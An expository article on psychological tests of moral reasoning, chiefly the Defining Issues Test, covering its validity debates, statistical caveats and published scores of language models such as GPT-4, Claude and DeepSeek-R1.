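Misconduct is common enough among medical students to study directly. Yavari (2016), in *Does medical education erode medical trainees' ethical attitude and behavior?*, cites a Scottish study in which about a quarter of students had recorded a normal nervous system examination for patients they hadn't examined. Other studies found that many students cheat in exams, and that a significant number of residents in one American programme had falsified credentials when applying for fellowships. In a survey of students at six Pennsylvania medical schools, most felt that their principles had eroded, 58 per cent said they had done something they believed was unethical, and 52 per cent said they had misled a patient.

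These figures rely largely on what students admitted, and only 665 of the 1,853 students in the Pennsylvania survey replied. The surveys also did not include a test of moral reasoning, so we can't tell whether the students who wrote false notes or misled patients would have scored lower on the DIT than their classmates. But more than half the respondents said they had acted against their own principles, so ignorance of those principles can't be the main problem.

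A school that wants to predict misconduct can also look at students' past behaviour. The University of California, San Francisco, has recorded unprofessional behaviour across all four years of medical school since 1995, and *Unprofessional Behavior in Medical School Is Associated with Subsequent Disciplinary Action* (2004) reports a link between such behaviour and later discipline by a state board. In 2005, Maxine Papadakis and colleagues extended this work to three medical schools, comparing 235 doctors whom state boards had disciplined with 469 others from the same schools and graduation years. The odds of later discipline were three times as high for doctors with unprofessional behaviour on their student records.

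An odds ratio of 3 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.29 when the two groups compared are equal in size. Past conduct therefore seems to predict misconduct somewhat better than moral reasoning does, since the correlation for moral reasoning is about 0.20, though the two figures come from different people and different outcomes. Past conduct is still a weak guide to what any one student will do. If boards discipline 1 doctor in 100, and a fifth of all students have such a record, only about 2 per cent of those with a record will ever face discipline.

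### How a strong link could produce a weak correlation

A correlation of 0.20 could mean that moral reasoning has little to do with conduct. It could also mean that the connection is stronger than it looks, because errors in measuring two things make them appear less closely related than they are. Statisticians call this attenuation and calculate it as follows:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the conduct measure)

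Suppose the true correlation is 0.50, the DIT has a reliability of 0.75, and supervisors' ratings have a reliability of 0.60. The observed correlation will be 0.50 × √(0.75 × 0.60), or about 0.34. With the same reliabilities, an observed correlation of 0.20 implies a true one of about 0.30.

Studies usually measure conduct less reliably than moral reasoning. *To kill or not to kill*, a review of tests of moral decision-making, finds adequate evidence that the DIT's results are consistent and stable. A single act is a much less reliable sign of how someone generally behaves, because it may depend on whether they were tired or thought nobody would notice. If one opportunity to cheat has a reliability of 0.20, a true correlation of 0.50 would show up as only 0.19. This low reliability may be another reason why honesty had the lowest figure in the meta-analysis. Researchers would do better to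 add up many observations of the same person over months.

A narrow range of scores has a similar effect. Medical students have all passed the same selection, and they differ from each other less than people in general do. If u is the standard deviation of scores in the narrow group divided by that in the wider one, and r is the correlation in the wider group, then

correlation in the narrow group = u × r ÷ √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

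The P scores of the 596 Illinois medical students had a standard deviation of 14.3, compared with 17.2 in the 1999 trial, so u, the ratio of the two, is 0.83. A correlation of 0.34 in the wider group would fall to 0.29 among the medical students. This fairly small drop already includes most of the reliability lost by testing similar people, so subtracting that loss separately would count most of it twice.

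Scores vary more in some professional groups. Baldwin and Bunch (2000), in *Moral reasoning, professionalism, and the teaching of ethics to orthopaedic surgeons*, tested 80 orthopaedic surgeons and found scores that ranged from the level of junior high school students to that of moral philosophers. A narrow range of scores is therefore unlikely to explain a weak correlation among surgeons like these. The DIT has a different limitation in groups where nearly everyone scores high. *To kill or not to kill* points out that the test measures how far people's moral reasoning has developed, so it is of limited use for studying disagreements between morally mature people, such as those between utilitarians and people who put duties first.

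Rest's four component model gives another reason to expect modest correlations, because it treats good judgment as only one of four things that moral action requires. Suppose each component is adequate in 80 per cent of people, the four are independent, and a person acts well only when all four are adequate. Then 41 per cent of people will act well (0.8⁴). Good judgment is necessary for acting well in this example, but only 51 per cent of the people who have it will act well, and its correlation with good conduct is only 0.42. With the same measurement errors as before, a researcher would observe a correlation of about 0.28.

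The example depends on the components being unrelated, and Bebeau reports that competence in one does not predict competence in the others. The DIT also includes a Utilizer score, which measures how consistent people's choices of action are with the considerations they rank highly. Someone with a low score may rank principles first but decide on other grounds, even when the decision is only hypothetical.

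A correlation of 0.20 is equally compatible with moral reasoning playing an important or a minor part in conduct. To find out which, researchers would have to measure all four components in the same people and then observe their conduct repeatedly, ideally with observers who do not know the scores.

### Predicting for a class and for an applicant

Small correlations can matter in large groups. Suppose a school has 400 students, 40 of whom will one day have a serious conduct problem, and the correlation between DIT scores and good conduct is 0.20. About 15 of the 40 will be among the 100 students with the lowest scores, and about 6 will be among the 100 with the highest. If the school could offer extra supervision to only 100 students, it would reach more than twice as many of the 40 by choosing the lowest scorers instead of the highest.

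Using the same scores to reject applicants would be much harder to defend. Rejecting the bottom 100 would exclude 15 people who would later have caused problems and 85 who would not. It would also admit the other 25 who would cause problems. Because a single P score is typically off by about 8 points, many applicants near the cut-off would fall on the other side of it if they were tested on another day.

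As a group, students who miss a 10-point rise in P score during training fall about 0.7 standard deviations behind those who gain it, based on the spread of the Illinois scores. If scores and conduct have a correlation of 0.20, their conduct would be only about 0.14 standard deviations worse on average. This estimate assumes that moral reasoning causes the difference in conduct and that whatever held back their scores doesn't affect their behavior in other ways. A hospital would struggle to notice such a small difference, but across thousands of doctors it could still affect many patients.

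*Should moral reasoning serve as a criterion for student and resident selection?* (2000) proposes considering moral reasoning in admissions. It argues that academic criteria have not predicted clinical performance well, and cites studies that link moral reasoning to the performance of medical students, residents, and dental and nursing students, and to surgeons' malpractice claims. The people tested in those studies had little to gain from a high score. Applicants would have a strong reason to rank highly the considerations they thought the school wanted, and the scoring checks would not detect this.

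## Does the test measure politics, verbal skill or culture instead?

Critics have suggested that a school that chose applicants by their DIT scores might be choosing the more liberal ones or the better readers. Others have objected that the test favours men or Western cultures. Still others accept that the test measures principled thinking but deny that more of it makes a person more moral.

### Politics

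Emler, Renwick and Malone objected in 1983 that the DIT measures politics rather than moral reasoning. They had people who called themselves left-wing, moderate or right-wing fill in the test twice, once as themselves and once as they thought a radical or a conservative would. Left-wing participants had the highest P scores when answering as themselves. Right-wing and moderate participants raised their P scores when they answered as a radical.

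If a low score means that someone can't yet follow principled arguments, they shouldn't be able to raise it by pretending to be someone else, just as nobody can do better on a vocabulary test by pretending to be a professor. Emler and his colleagues concluded that "moral reasoning and political attitudes are by and large one and the same thing". Narvaez, Getz and colleagues (1999) quote this conclusion in *Individual Moral Judgment and Cultural Ideologies* to dispute it.

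Fisher and Sweeney, who study ethics in accounting, found the same pattern in 112 accounting students in 1998 and again in 137 students a year later. In their third experiment, with 221 students, some took the test with the normal instructions, and the liberals among them scored well above the moderates and conservatives (p < 0.001). The other students had to identify the statements "designed to represent the highest level of moral judgment", and their scores were about the same across political groups (p = 0.92). Conservatives apparently recognized the postconventional items as well as liberals did but ranked them lower when asked for their own opinion.

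Bernardi, Bean and Massey (2004) could not reproduce the role-playing result. In *The influence of political ideology on DIT scores*, 115 business students took a three-story DIT twice, and pretending to be an extreme liberal or conservative made no significant difference to their scores. Before the role-playing, liberals scored slightly lower than conservatives. They suggest that Fisher and Sweeney erred by counting only the middle point of a seven-point scale as moderate. But when Bernardi's team regrouped their own students the same way, they still found no shift, so the grouping probably doesn't explain why the two studies' results differ.

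The students are a more likely explanation. They were in their first two years of college and averaged 27.4, while random answers on these three stories would average about 25. Students who rank postconventional items so low may not know which ones a liberal would pick. The groups were also small. If half of the 35 conservatives answered as liberals, only about 17 people tested whether conservatives can raise their scores, and random error could easily hide a rise of 5 points.

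Defenders of the DIT acknowledge that it overlaps with politics. In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) put the typical correlation between DIT scores and political attitudes at 0.40 to 0.65, so the two share between 16 and 42 per cent of their variation. They expected a link because they thought that people who move from maintaining norms to postconventional thinking stop supporting authorities automatically and start holding them to account, which usually makes liberal positions more appealing to them. They compare the two measures to height and weight, which are correlated but distinct.

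The range of 0.40 to 0.65 may be too high. Narvaez and colleagues describe the underlying review as covering 37 statistically significant associations, and including only significant results leaves out the weak ones. A later meta-analysis of 14 studies with 12,814 participants found an average effect of only −0.07 for political orientation. The results probably depend a lot on how studies measure politics. Questions about free speech and the rights of the accused are closer to the content of the DIT than a question about whether someone is a liberal.

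The main reply to Emler is that DIT scores predict things that political attitudes do not. Narvaez and colleagues tested this in two churches in the same Minnesota neighbourhood, one liberal and one conservative. The 96 members with complete answers took the DIT, rated their own politics on a five-point scale and answered questions about their religious beliefs. A formula combining these measures predicted the members' opinions on 40 human rights issues, including abortion, free speech and religion in schools, with a correlation of 0.79. The same formula reached 0.77 in a secular sample.

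These are high figures, but they don't show that the DIT measures something other than politics. A single question about political identity is a crude measure, and a second crude measure of the same outlook would also improve the prediction. Suppose that the DIT and the political question both measure nothing but political outlook, and that each has a correlation of 0.70 with it. Opinions on rights have a correlation of 0.90 with the same outlook. Either measure alone would then have a correlation of 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63 with opinions, and the two measures together would reach

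R = √(2 × 0.63² ÷ (1 + 0.49)) = 0.73

where 0.49 is the correlation between the two measures. The DIT would seem to add something of its own even though it added only a second reading of the same thing.

Results that have little to do with political opinion are better evidence for the DIT. Rest and colleagues report correlations in the 0.60s between DIT scores and tests of how well people understand moral arguments. Liberal opinions alone seem unlikely to produce such a correlation. A P score probably reflects both understanding and preference, with politics affecting the preference. A conservative's low score is therefore particularly hard to interpret, because it might come from weaker understanding or from different preferences.

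### Can people fake a high score?

If respondents can raise their scores by playing a radical, they should also be able to raise them when told to do well. McGeorge tested this in 1975 by having participants take the DIT twice and telling some of them to fake a good or a bad result on one occasion. Those told to fake a bad result scored lower, but those told to fake a good one did not score higher. Hau, in *Moral Development and the Ability to Fake in a Moral Judgment Test*, asked Chinese junior high school students to answer like someone with high principles of justice, and they couldn't raise their scores either.

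Fisher and Sweeney's conservatives scored higher when they had to look for the highest level of judgment (p < 0.05). Bernardi and colleagues therefore go too far when they take McGeorge's result as proof that people can't inflate their scores because they can't identify arguments beyond their own level. Adolescents may fail to raise their scores because they don't understand the postconventional items, as Hau's study suggests, but many adults understand those items and prefer others. An instruction to look good may also be too vague to help. Someone who believes in law and order would suppose that a good person ranks the law first, whereas an instruction to answer as a radical gives them a useful hint.

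Thoma, Barnett and colleagues (1999), in *What does the DIT measure?*, reply that such experiments prove only that instructions can change scores and provide no direct evidence about what the test measures under normal conditions. This is reasonable, since a depression questionnaire may still work for people who answer honestly even though a healthy person can fake depression on it. But the experiments do undermine the claim that a score shows the highest level of reasoning a person is capable of.

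### Verbal ability

The DIT involves a lot of reading, and its postconventional items tend to be abstract, so it may partly measure verbal skill. *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct from Verbal-Ability* (Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow, 1995) reports two studies of adolescents in the top 0.5 per cent for intellectual ability. They scored higher on the DIT than their average peers and than college freshmen four or five years older. Of the psychological variables studied, only verbal ability seemed to account for their advantage. Sanders and colleagues advised anyone who studies moral reasoning to measure verbal ability as well.

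It is unsurprising that clever 13-year-olds do well on the test, since people can't prefer an argument they don't understand. The finding is more of a problem when researchers use DIT scores to predict something else that verbal ability also affects. Supervisors' ratings of medical residents are an example, because articulate residents tend to impress. The following formula removes the part of a correlation that runs through verbal ability:

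partial correlation = (r₁ − r₂ × r₃) ÷ √((1 − r₂²) × (1 − r₃²))

In this formula, r₁ is the correlation between DIT scores and ratings, r₂ is the correlation between DIT scores and verbal ability, and r₃ is the correlation between ratings and verbal ability. If these were 0.20, 0.40 and 0.30, adjusting for verbal ability would reduce the correlation between DIT scores and ratings to 0.09, less than half its original size.

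Rest and colleagues answer with a review of more than 20 studies, in which DIT scores still predicted the expected outcomes after researchers controlled for verbal ability or general intelligence. Another study tested 61 late adolescents and young adults in 1977 and again in 1979, and found that their DIT scores rose significantly even after controlling for verbal ability. A vocabulary test could not have replaced the DIT in these studies, but Sanders and colleagues' advice still holds for comparisons between groups with different schooling, or between native speakers and people taking the test in a second language.

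### Gender and care

In her 1982 book *In a Different Voice*, Carol Gilligan objected that Kohlberg had built his theory on a sample of boys and then found that girls fell short of it. She argued that women more often think about moral problems in terms of care and responsibility for particular people, and that Kohlberg's scoring ranked this below reasoning about rights and rules.

If the DIT had inherited this bias, women should score lower. Rest and colleagues report that gender accounts for less than 0.5 per cent of the variation in scores, equivalent to a correlation below about 0.07. When men's and women's scores do differ, women usually score higher. In Zagreb, Hren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.20 between being a woman and a higher postconventional score among medical students, and 0.12 among young adults outside university. The correlation for medical students implies that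 women scored about 5 points higher on average. A class that went from 50 to 70 per cent women would therefore average about 1 point higher without any change in how men or women reason. That increase is enough to matter in studies that compare year groups, and Hren and colleagues adjusted for it.

Even if men and women have equal average scores, individual items could still favour one sex. To check for this, researchers compare men and women with the same total score and look for items that the two groups answer differently. Choi and colleagues did this with a short version of the DIT and found no such item. However, only 81 of their 353 students were men and their threshold for significance was strict (p < 0.002), so they could have missed a moderate bias.

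None of this answers Gilligan's deeper criticism, which is about what kinds of moral reasoning deserve credit. The DIT has no schema for care, and in the famine story even the item about the loving father counts as personal interest. Gilligan described care as developing too, from looking after oneself, to self-sacrifice, to taking responsibility for both oneself and others. Rest and colleagues do include "engendering caring and intimacy among people" among the ideals on which a postconventional thinker might want to build a society. But that is a principle about care, and a nurse who stays late with a frightened patient may never think of what they are doing as applying a principle. So the DIT doesn't seem unfair to women, but it reveals little about how well men or women reason about care.

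### Culture and translation

Kohlberg believed that people everywhere go through the same stages, though some get further than others. John Snarey examined this claim in 1985 by reviewing 45 studies from 27 countries, all based on Kohlberg's interview. The lower stages appeared almost everywhere. Postconventional reasoning appeared mainly among urban, middle-class people and not at all in traditional village societies. Snarey suspected that this was partly because the scoring missed principled arguments based on communal ideals, such as those of people on an Israeli kibbutz.

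The DIT avoids the problem of coders misunderstanding what people say, but it limits respondents to a fixed list of considerations. A respondent whose best argument isn't on the list gets no credit for it. For example, where people regard feeding one's family as a public duty, ranking the loving father item first may express a widely shared norm, but the test will still score it as personal interest.

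Rest's group dropped Kohlberg's claim of universality and treated similarity between cultures as a question for research. They also came to see morality as something communities work out through debate, so it may differ between communities. This position is more modest but harder to defend, because they still held that higher scores are ethically better. If communities can reach different moralities through open discussion, it is unclear why a test written in Minnesota should rank people in all of them.

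Translation may also affect scores. For the Zagreb studies, Hren and colleagues had the DIT-2 translated into Croatian and back into English, and compared the result with the original. They also changed the characters' names and adapted small parts of three of the five stories to Croatian conditions. Back-translation catches mistakes in wording, but it can't show whether a phrase such as "basic claim" sounds as weighty in Croatian as in English, so a difference of a few points between Zagreb and Texas could come from the translation.

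Researchers have extended checks for biased items to politics and religion. In *Validating the behavioral Defining Issues Test across different genders*, Han (2023) compared groups that included Republicans, Democrats, Catholics and Evangelical Protestants on the short version, and found no item with a bias large enough to matter in practice. But the method matches people by their total score and looks for items that stand out from the rest. If every postconventional item leaned slightly towards liberals, the total would lean the same way and no item would stand out. Han's result makes it unlikely that a few badly written items create the political differences, but it doesn't refute Emler.

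### Reasons that come after the verdict

In "The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail" (2001), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt challenged the assumption that moral reasoning usually leads to moral judgment. He argued that people mostly reach a verdict by quick intuition and then look for reasons to defend it. In one of his examples, an adult brother and sister sleep together once, in secret, with reliable contraception and no ill effects. Most people immediately say this was wrong. When an interviewer points out that none of the harms they mention applies, many can't give another reason but don't change their minds.

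The DIT's layout makes this a real concern because respondents choose an action before they rate any considerations. A person who immediately feels that Singh should steal the food may then look for items that support stealing, such as the postconventional item about laws that get in the way of a basic claim. A person who recoils from theft will find support in the item about upholding the law, which earns no points. These two people could get very different scores even if they had reasoned equally little.

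Rest's group anticipated part of this argument by treating moral knowledge as largely tacit. They also found that people with one dominant schema tick "can't decide" less often and choose actions more consistent with their ratings, which they take as a sign that schemas guide decisions. But Haidt could explain this just as well, since someone with a strong gut feeling will also decide quickly and pick reasons to match.

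To argue against interviews, Rest and colleagues cite an experiment that raises a similar doubt about their own test. Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc flashed irregular shapes too briefly for people to notice them. The participants later liked those shapes better than new ones, without knowing why. Exposure alone could also make phrases such as "social cooperation" more appealing, so the worry that ethics courses only teach the language of the test may apply to university education in general.

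Researchers could test this by having half the respondents rank the considerations before choosing an action. They could also change who benefits, for example by making the candidate in the newspaper story a liberal for some readers and a conservative for others. If rankings depended on respondents' sympathies, that would support Haidt's explanation.

### More postconventional or more moral?

Even if the test survived all of these challenges and measured postconventional thinking perfectly, we would still need a philosophical argument to show that a person with a P score of 60 reasons better than one with a score of 30. Rest and colleagues defend their view that "higher is better" by arguing that someone who appeals only to existing law confuses what is with what ought to be.

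They also argue that the postconventional standard is politically neutral. The communitarian Michael Walzer, the libertarian Robert Nozick and Rawls all meet it. It excludes Nietzsche, people who regard moral statements as mere expressions of feeling, and people who base morality on God's will and allow no questions about it. Many believers would say that last exclusion takes a side in the dispute at issue.

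Even if the definition of postconventional reasoning is neutral, the test items may not be. A thoughtful conservative might hold that long-standing laws contain more wisdom than any individual's principles, and that people who set them aside usually do harm. This argument is about the common good and open to debate, so it seems to qualify as postconventional. But on the test, this person might well rank upholding the law first, just like someone who has never questioned a law. The National Association of Scholars' *Moral Maturity or Rigid Ideology?* asks whether conservatives simply tend to care more about particular people and places, and whether that makes them less mature.

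Some support for this objection comes from Rest's group, who say that people admire impartiality in public life, but loyalty and devotion to those close to them in personal life. A person can be excellent at one and poor at the other, and the DIT deals mainly with public life. A "more postconventional" person therefore gives more weight to shareable ideals when judging rules and institutions. Whether that person is more moral also depends on how they treat other people and whether the ideals they favour are good.

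### Which comparisons are at risk?

The objections about verbal ability and culture are strongest when researchers compare different kinds of people. For example, the Mexican doctors who outscored adults without a degree had presumably also read far more.

Retesting the same students removes most of these problems, since their sex and native language stay the same and their verbal ability probably changes little. It doesn't rule out politics, because if college makes students more liberal, some of the usual 10-point rise in P scores could come from that change. A medical class whose scores stayed the same might just have kept its political views. Researchers could test this by asking students about their politics each time and checking whether scores still rose among those whose views hadn't changed.

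Gilligan's point about care and the dispute over whether higher scores are better don't affect such comparisons, because they concern whether a change in the score is good. A critic who rejects Rest's ideal could accept that an ethics course raised P scores by 5 points and still see no reason to call that an improvement.

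## How have language models scored on the same tests?

Researchers can give a language model, unlike a student, the same questionnaire hundreds of times. They need to repeat the test because a model's answers can depend on details that shouldn't matter, such as whether a consideration is listed second or ninth. Published scores vary widely, even for the same model.

### From questionnaire to prompt

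Tanmay and colleagues put each dilemma into a single prompt containing the story, the 12 considerations as numbered statements, and the test's usual questions. They scored the answers as they would a person's.

The order of the statements matters because some models favour certain positions. Suppose a model, regardless of what the statements mean, always ranks those in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, as GPT-3 often did. It scores 70 if the three postconventional statements are in positions 1, 3 and 8, but 0 if they are in positions 2, 4 and 6.

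The team made 48 versions of each dilemma by combining eight orders of the twelve statements with all six orders of the three possible choices of action (for, against and "can't decide"). Averaging over the versions removes most of the effect of position, though eight of the roughly 479 million possible statement orders are too few to remove all of it.

They also set the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word, and at zero the model gives nearly the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt, so most of the variation between the 48 answers came from the shuffling.

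### The first scores, from 2023

The seven models in this study are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Five came from OpenAI (GPT-3, GPT-3.5, two versions of ChatGPT, and GPT-4), and the other two were Google's PaLM-2 and Meta's Llama2-Chat.

The team used five of the six original DIT dilemmas. They left out the one about a doctor who considers giving a suffering patient an overdose of painkillers, because most of the models did not answer it, presumably because of content filters. They also wrote four dilemmas that could not have been in the models' training data. In one, a software engineer called Timmy must choose between attending his best friend's wedding and fixing a bug that threatens customers' privacy. In another, Rajesh can rent a house in a strictly vegetarian neighbourhood if he keeps his meat-eating secret.

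GPT-4 had the highest average score, 55.68, and GPT-3 had the lowest, 29.84, just below the chance score of 30.56 for these nine dilemmas. GPT-3 could not follow the full prompt, so the team asked it only for an action and the top four statements.

PaLM-2 did not answer the Prisoner dilemma, which asks whether to report an escaped prisoner who has since led an exemplary life. On the other eight dilemmas, the average scores were 58.81 for GPT-4, 56.44 for the December 2022 version of ChatGPT, 52.85 for Llama2-Chat, 52.24 for PaLM-2, 51.55 for the July 2023 version of ChatGPT, 49.48 for GPT-3.5 and 31.20 for GPT-3. On these eight dilemmas, GPT-4 and the December 2022 ChatGPT both fall between 53 and 63, the range Tanmay and colleagues use for graduate students, although they describe GPT-4 as the only model at that level.

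Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues published scores by dilemma for three of these models in *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (2024). GPT-4 scored 87.1 on the Newspaper dilemma, where the maximum is 90, but only 30.7 on the Prisoner dilemma and 39.8 on the Webster dilemma, which is about whether to hire a member of a minority in a prejudiced community. By these figures, GPT-4 was about 6 points above chance on both the Prisoner and Webster dilemmas, while ChatGPT and Llama2-Chat were below chance on both. Tanmay and colleagues, however, say that no model beat chance on either.

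All of the models favoured hiring the minority applicant, but they scored low here because they ranked personal-interest considerations highly when giving their reasons. On the Prisoner dilemma, they mostly chose considerations about maintaining norms.

The four new dilemmas also raised the overall averages of ChatGPT and Llama2-Chat considerably. The July 2023 ChatGPT averaged 39.6 on the five original dilemmas and 58.7 on the new ones, and Llama2-Chat averaged 38.4 and 62.0. The chance score is 5 points higher on the new dilemmas, which explains at most about a quarter of either gap. On the original dilemmas, the only ones with human norms, both models scored slightly below the older range for college students and average adults. GPT-4 scored about the same on both sets, with 55.6 on the original dilemmas and 55.8 on the new ones.

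### The same dilemmas in other languages

Khandelwal and colleagues gave GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama2-Chat the nine dilemmas in five more languages, again in 48 versions each. They translated the dilemmas with Google's software and had native speakers check the results, which changed only a word or two per dilemma. They used the same software to translate the models' answers back into English for scoring. They dropped Arabic because two of the models ran out of space before finishing their answers, and dropped Hindi for Llama2-Chat because the prompts were too long for it to process.

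| Average P score | English | Spanish | Russian | Chinese | Swahili | Hindi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 55.7 | 54.1 | 53.3 | 49.4 | 47.4 | 42.4 |
| ChatGPT | 48.1 | 51.2 | 42.3 | 45.3 | 39.1 | 25.6 |
| Llama2-Chat | 48.9 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 36.2 | 30.3 | – |

The English column appears to reuse the answers from the 2023 study, since GPT-4's average is identical to two decimal places. It therefore doesn't confirm the earlier result.

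ChatGPT's Hindi score is less reliable than the table suggests. The table has no Hindi result for the Prisoner dilemma, and the published average of 25.6 seems to count it as zero. The other eight dilemmas average 28.8, still below the chance score of 31.3 for those eight. Several individual scores are round numbers, such as 10.00 and 20.00, which suggests that few answers were usable.

GPT-4 scored 13 points lower in Hindi, and about four fifths of that drop came from three dilemmas. Its score on the Heinz dilemma, for example, fell from 64.0 to 27.0, while its score on the Prisoner dilemma stayed at about 31. A model that understands a language poorly will choose nearly at random, so its score will move towards chance. The chance score on Heinz is 25, far below GPT-4's earlier 64.0.

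These results show more about how well the models handled each language than about the values of the people who speak it. Llama2-Chat sometimes answered in English when the prompt was in Swahili or even Chinese. Errors in translating the answers back could also have lowered the scores.

Language also affected the models' moral choices, sometimes even when it barely changed their scores. GPT-4 scored nearly as high in Russian as in English, but the actions it recommended differed more between those two languages than between English and any other language tested. Khandelwal and colleagues speculate that this reflects cultural values in the training text, but they couldn't check without access to that text, and they propose other explanations too.

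### Chatbots on the DIT-2

A 2025 preprint, *Exploring Large Language Models' Responses to Moral Reasoning Dilemmas*, reports results for seven chatbots on the DIT-2 and on an Intermediate Concepts Measure for school leaders. It covers Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok as well as OpenAI's models.

| Chatbot | P score | N2 score | Intermediate Concepts Measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
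| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72 | 71.1 | 0.86 |
| Gemini Advanced | 64 | 60.3 | 0.90 |
| Gemini | 58 | 52.1 | 0.86 |
| Grok | 48 | 48.0 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 55.1 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4 | 44 | 46.5 | 0.78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 18 | 36.2 | 0.32 |

Each chatbot probably took the test only once, so small differences between the scores in the table mean little. Every P score in the table is an even whole number. A single run of the DIT-2 always gives an even score, because each of its 50 ranking points is worth 2 per cent, but averages over several runs would rarely all be even whole numbers.

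GPT-4 and GPT-4o have the same P score, but GPT-4o's N2 score is 8.5 points higher, so its ratings must have separated postconventional items more clearly from personal-interest ones.

Chatbots with higher P scores on the DIT-2 also tended to agree more with the experts on the school cases in the Intermediate Concepts Measure. The correlation between the two scores is 0.89, but it drops to 0.64 without GPT-3.5, which came last on both tests. With only six chatbots left, that is weak evidence that the tests measure the same thing in models.

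The preprint gives typical graduate-level P scores as 38.5 to 42.3. GPT-4's score of 44 is above that range but well below the older norms.

The newest models with published DIT scores are those that Han and Chua tested in the last week of August 2025. Over ten runs of the DIT-2, the average P and N2 scores were 63.8 and 64.3 for GPT-5, 63.0 and 65.8 for Claude 4, 59.4 and 57.9 for GPT-4o, and 57.6 and 58.7 for Claude 4.1. All four chatbots got the consolidated postconventional profile in every run. They also answered the DIT-2's own story about a doctor and an overdose, the subject on which most of the 2023 models gave no answer.

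Newer versions did not always score higher. GPT-5 scored 4.4 points higher than GPT-4o, but Claude 4.1 scored 5.4 points lower than Claude 4, and both differences were statistically significant. Han and Chua suggest that frequent adjustments during training limited Claude 4.1's performance, but their study contains no evidence about how Anthropic trained it.

The paper also contains some errors. According to the text, GPT-5 scored significantly higher on personal interest than either Claude model, but in the table of averages GPT-5 has the lowest score of the four models, 14.8, compared with 20.6 for Claude 4 and 22.4 for Claude 4.1. The table also lists a mean P score of 57.6 for Claude 4.1 with a standard deviation of 1.14. Ten complete forms cannot produce that combination, because each form has an even score. The averages may still be right, but the published standard deviations need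 checking.

DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, did much worse. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanovic, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested it with the prompt from the multilingual study and got P scores of 35 in English and 29 in Chinese. Those scores are about 20 points below GPT-4's in the same languages and not far from chance. Khandelwal worked on both studies, so differences in how the teams applied the prompt are unlikely to explain the gap. Evidently, neither a later release date nor more reasoning before the answer guarantees a high P score.

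### Why do scores for the same model differ?

GPT-4 scored 55.7 in the 2023 study and 44 in the preprint. GPT-4o scored 44 in the preprint and 59.4 in Han and Chua's study. The largest gap is for GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. The free version averaged 48.1 in July 2023, but GPT-3.5 scored 18 in the preprint.

The choice of dilemmas could explain GPT-4's 11.7-point gap. Its scores on the nine dilemmas from 2023 had a standard deviation of about 17 points. If its scores on the DIT-2 stories vary as much, the average for five stories will typically differ from the average for nine other dilemmas by 9 or 10 points, even if nothing else has changed.

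Different stories cannot explain GPT-4o's gap of 15.4 points, because both studies used the five DIT-2 stories. Ordinary variation between runs is not enough to explain it either. Han and Chua report a standard deviation of 2.9 for GPT-4o's P score, so a score of 44 would be more than five standard deviations below its average. Even if the true spread were twice as large, such a low score would be rare.

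The model itself may have changed, since companies update chatbots without renaming them. In the 2023 study, two versions of ChatGPT released seven months apart differed by 4.9 points on the same eight dilemmas. An update could therefore explain part of the gap, though 15 points would be a large change.

Differences in the prompts or model settings are another possibility. Scimex's *Chatbots make inconsistent moral judgements* describes a study in which chatbots sometimes changed their choice in dilemmas about a car when the researchers labelled the options with letters instead of numbers. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), which tested nine leading models by a different method, changing only the temperature shifted the rate at which models violated the study's conditions for moral competence by up to 48 percentage points.

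GPT-4o's N2 scores were much closer in the two studies, at 55.1 and 57.9. Since N2 also uses the ratings, the results seem to differ mainly in which four items GPT-4o ranked highest. A model that rates six or seven items as highly important has to break ties when it ranks them, and small changes in wording could easily affect which it picks.

Repeating a test does not solve this problem unless the researchers also vary the prompt. Han and Chua used the same prompts in every run and do not mention shuffling the items. If GPT-5 favours items near the top of the list, it will do so in all ten runs, and the scores will look consistent. Their small standard deviations therefore show how much a score varies when the wording and order stay the same. Tanmay and colleagues, who changed the order each time, found large differences between runs for every model.

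Researchers could find the cause by giving one fixed version of a model both sets of prompts, with the items shuffled in each. Until someone does, a 5-point gap between models tested in different studies isn't good evidence that one favours principles more than the other.

### Scores on the Moral Competence Test

Language models look weaker on the Moral Competence Test than on the DIT-2, at least in their 2023 versions. In *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems*, Rashid, Skelly and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 take the test 50 times each between May and July 2023. Each time, the model rated 24 arguments about the workers' and the doctor's dilemmas from −4 (completely unacceptable) to +4 (completely acceptable). The average C-score was 19.3 for GPT-3.5 and 29.0 for GPT-4.

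Both models gave higher ratings to arguments from the higher stages, but also to arguments for the side they took. In the workers' dilemma, GPT-4 gave the stage 5 argument against the break-in an average of 3.7 and the one for it only 1.0. Someone who judged arguments only by moral quality would have rated the two about the same. The models were worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones in the doctor's dilemma, where the Brazilian medical students also did worst.

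Rashid and colleagues call both scores "medium", which in their version runs from 10 to 29. *Assessing moral competence in medical and psychology students* gives a finer scale from Lind, on which 10 to 19.9 is low, 20 to 29.9 is sufficient and 30 or above is high. On that scale, GPT-3.5 was at the top of the low band and GPT-4 was near the top of the sufficient band. GPT-4's average was almost the same as the Czech first-year medical students' 29.4, and GPT-3.5 scored a little below the fifth-years' 21.9.

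A student with a C-score of 29 and a model that averages 29 may still differ in consistency. When each model answered the same questions 50 times, its scores had a standard deviation of about 11 points, more than half the roughly 18 points between students in Halle. If its scores were normally distributed, GPT-3.5 would have scored below 10 in about one run in five.

Bajpai, Sameer and Fatima (2025) also used the Moral Competence Test and found that people consistently did better than chatbots, including ChatGPT. But Rashid and colleagues consider their models comparable to doctors in training. Both findings could be correct, because average C-scores for the medical students described earlier range from 11 to almost 35, so the result depends heavily on which people researchers compare the models with.

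### No published scores for the models of 2026

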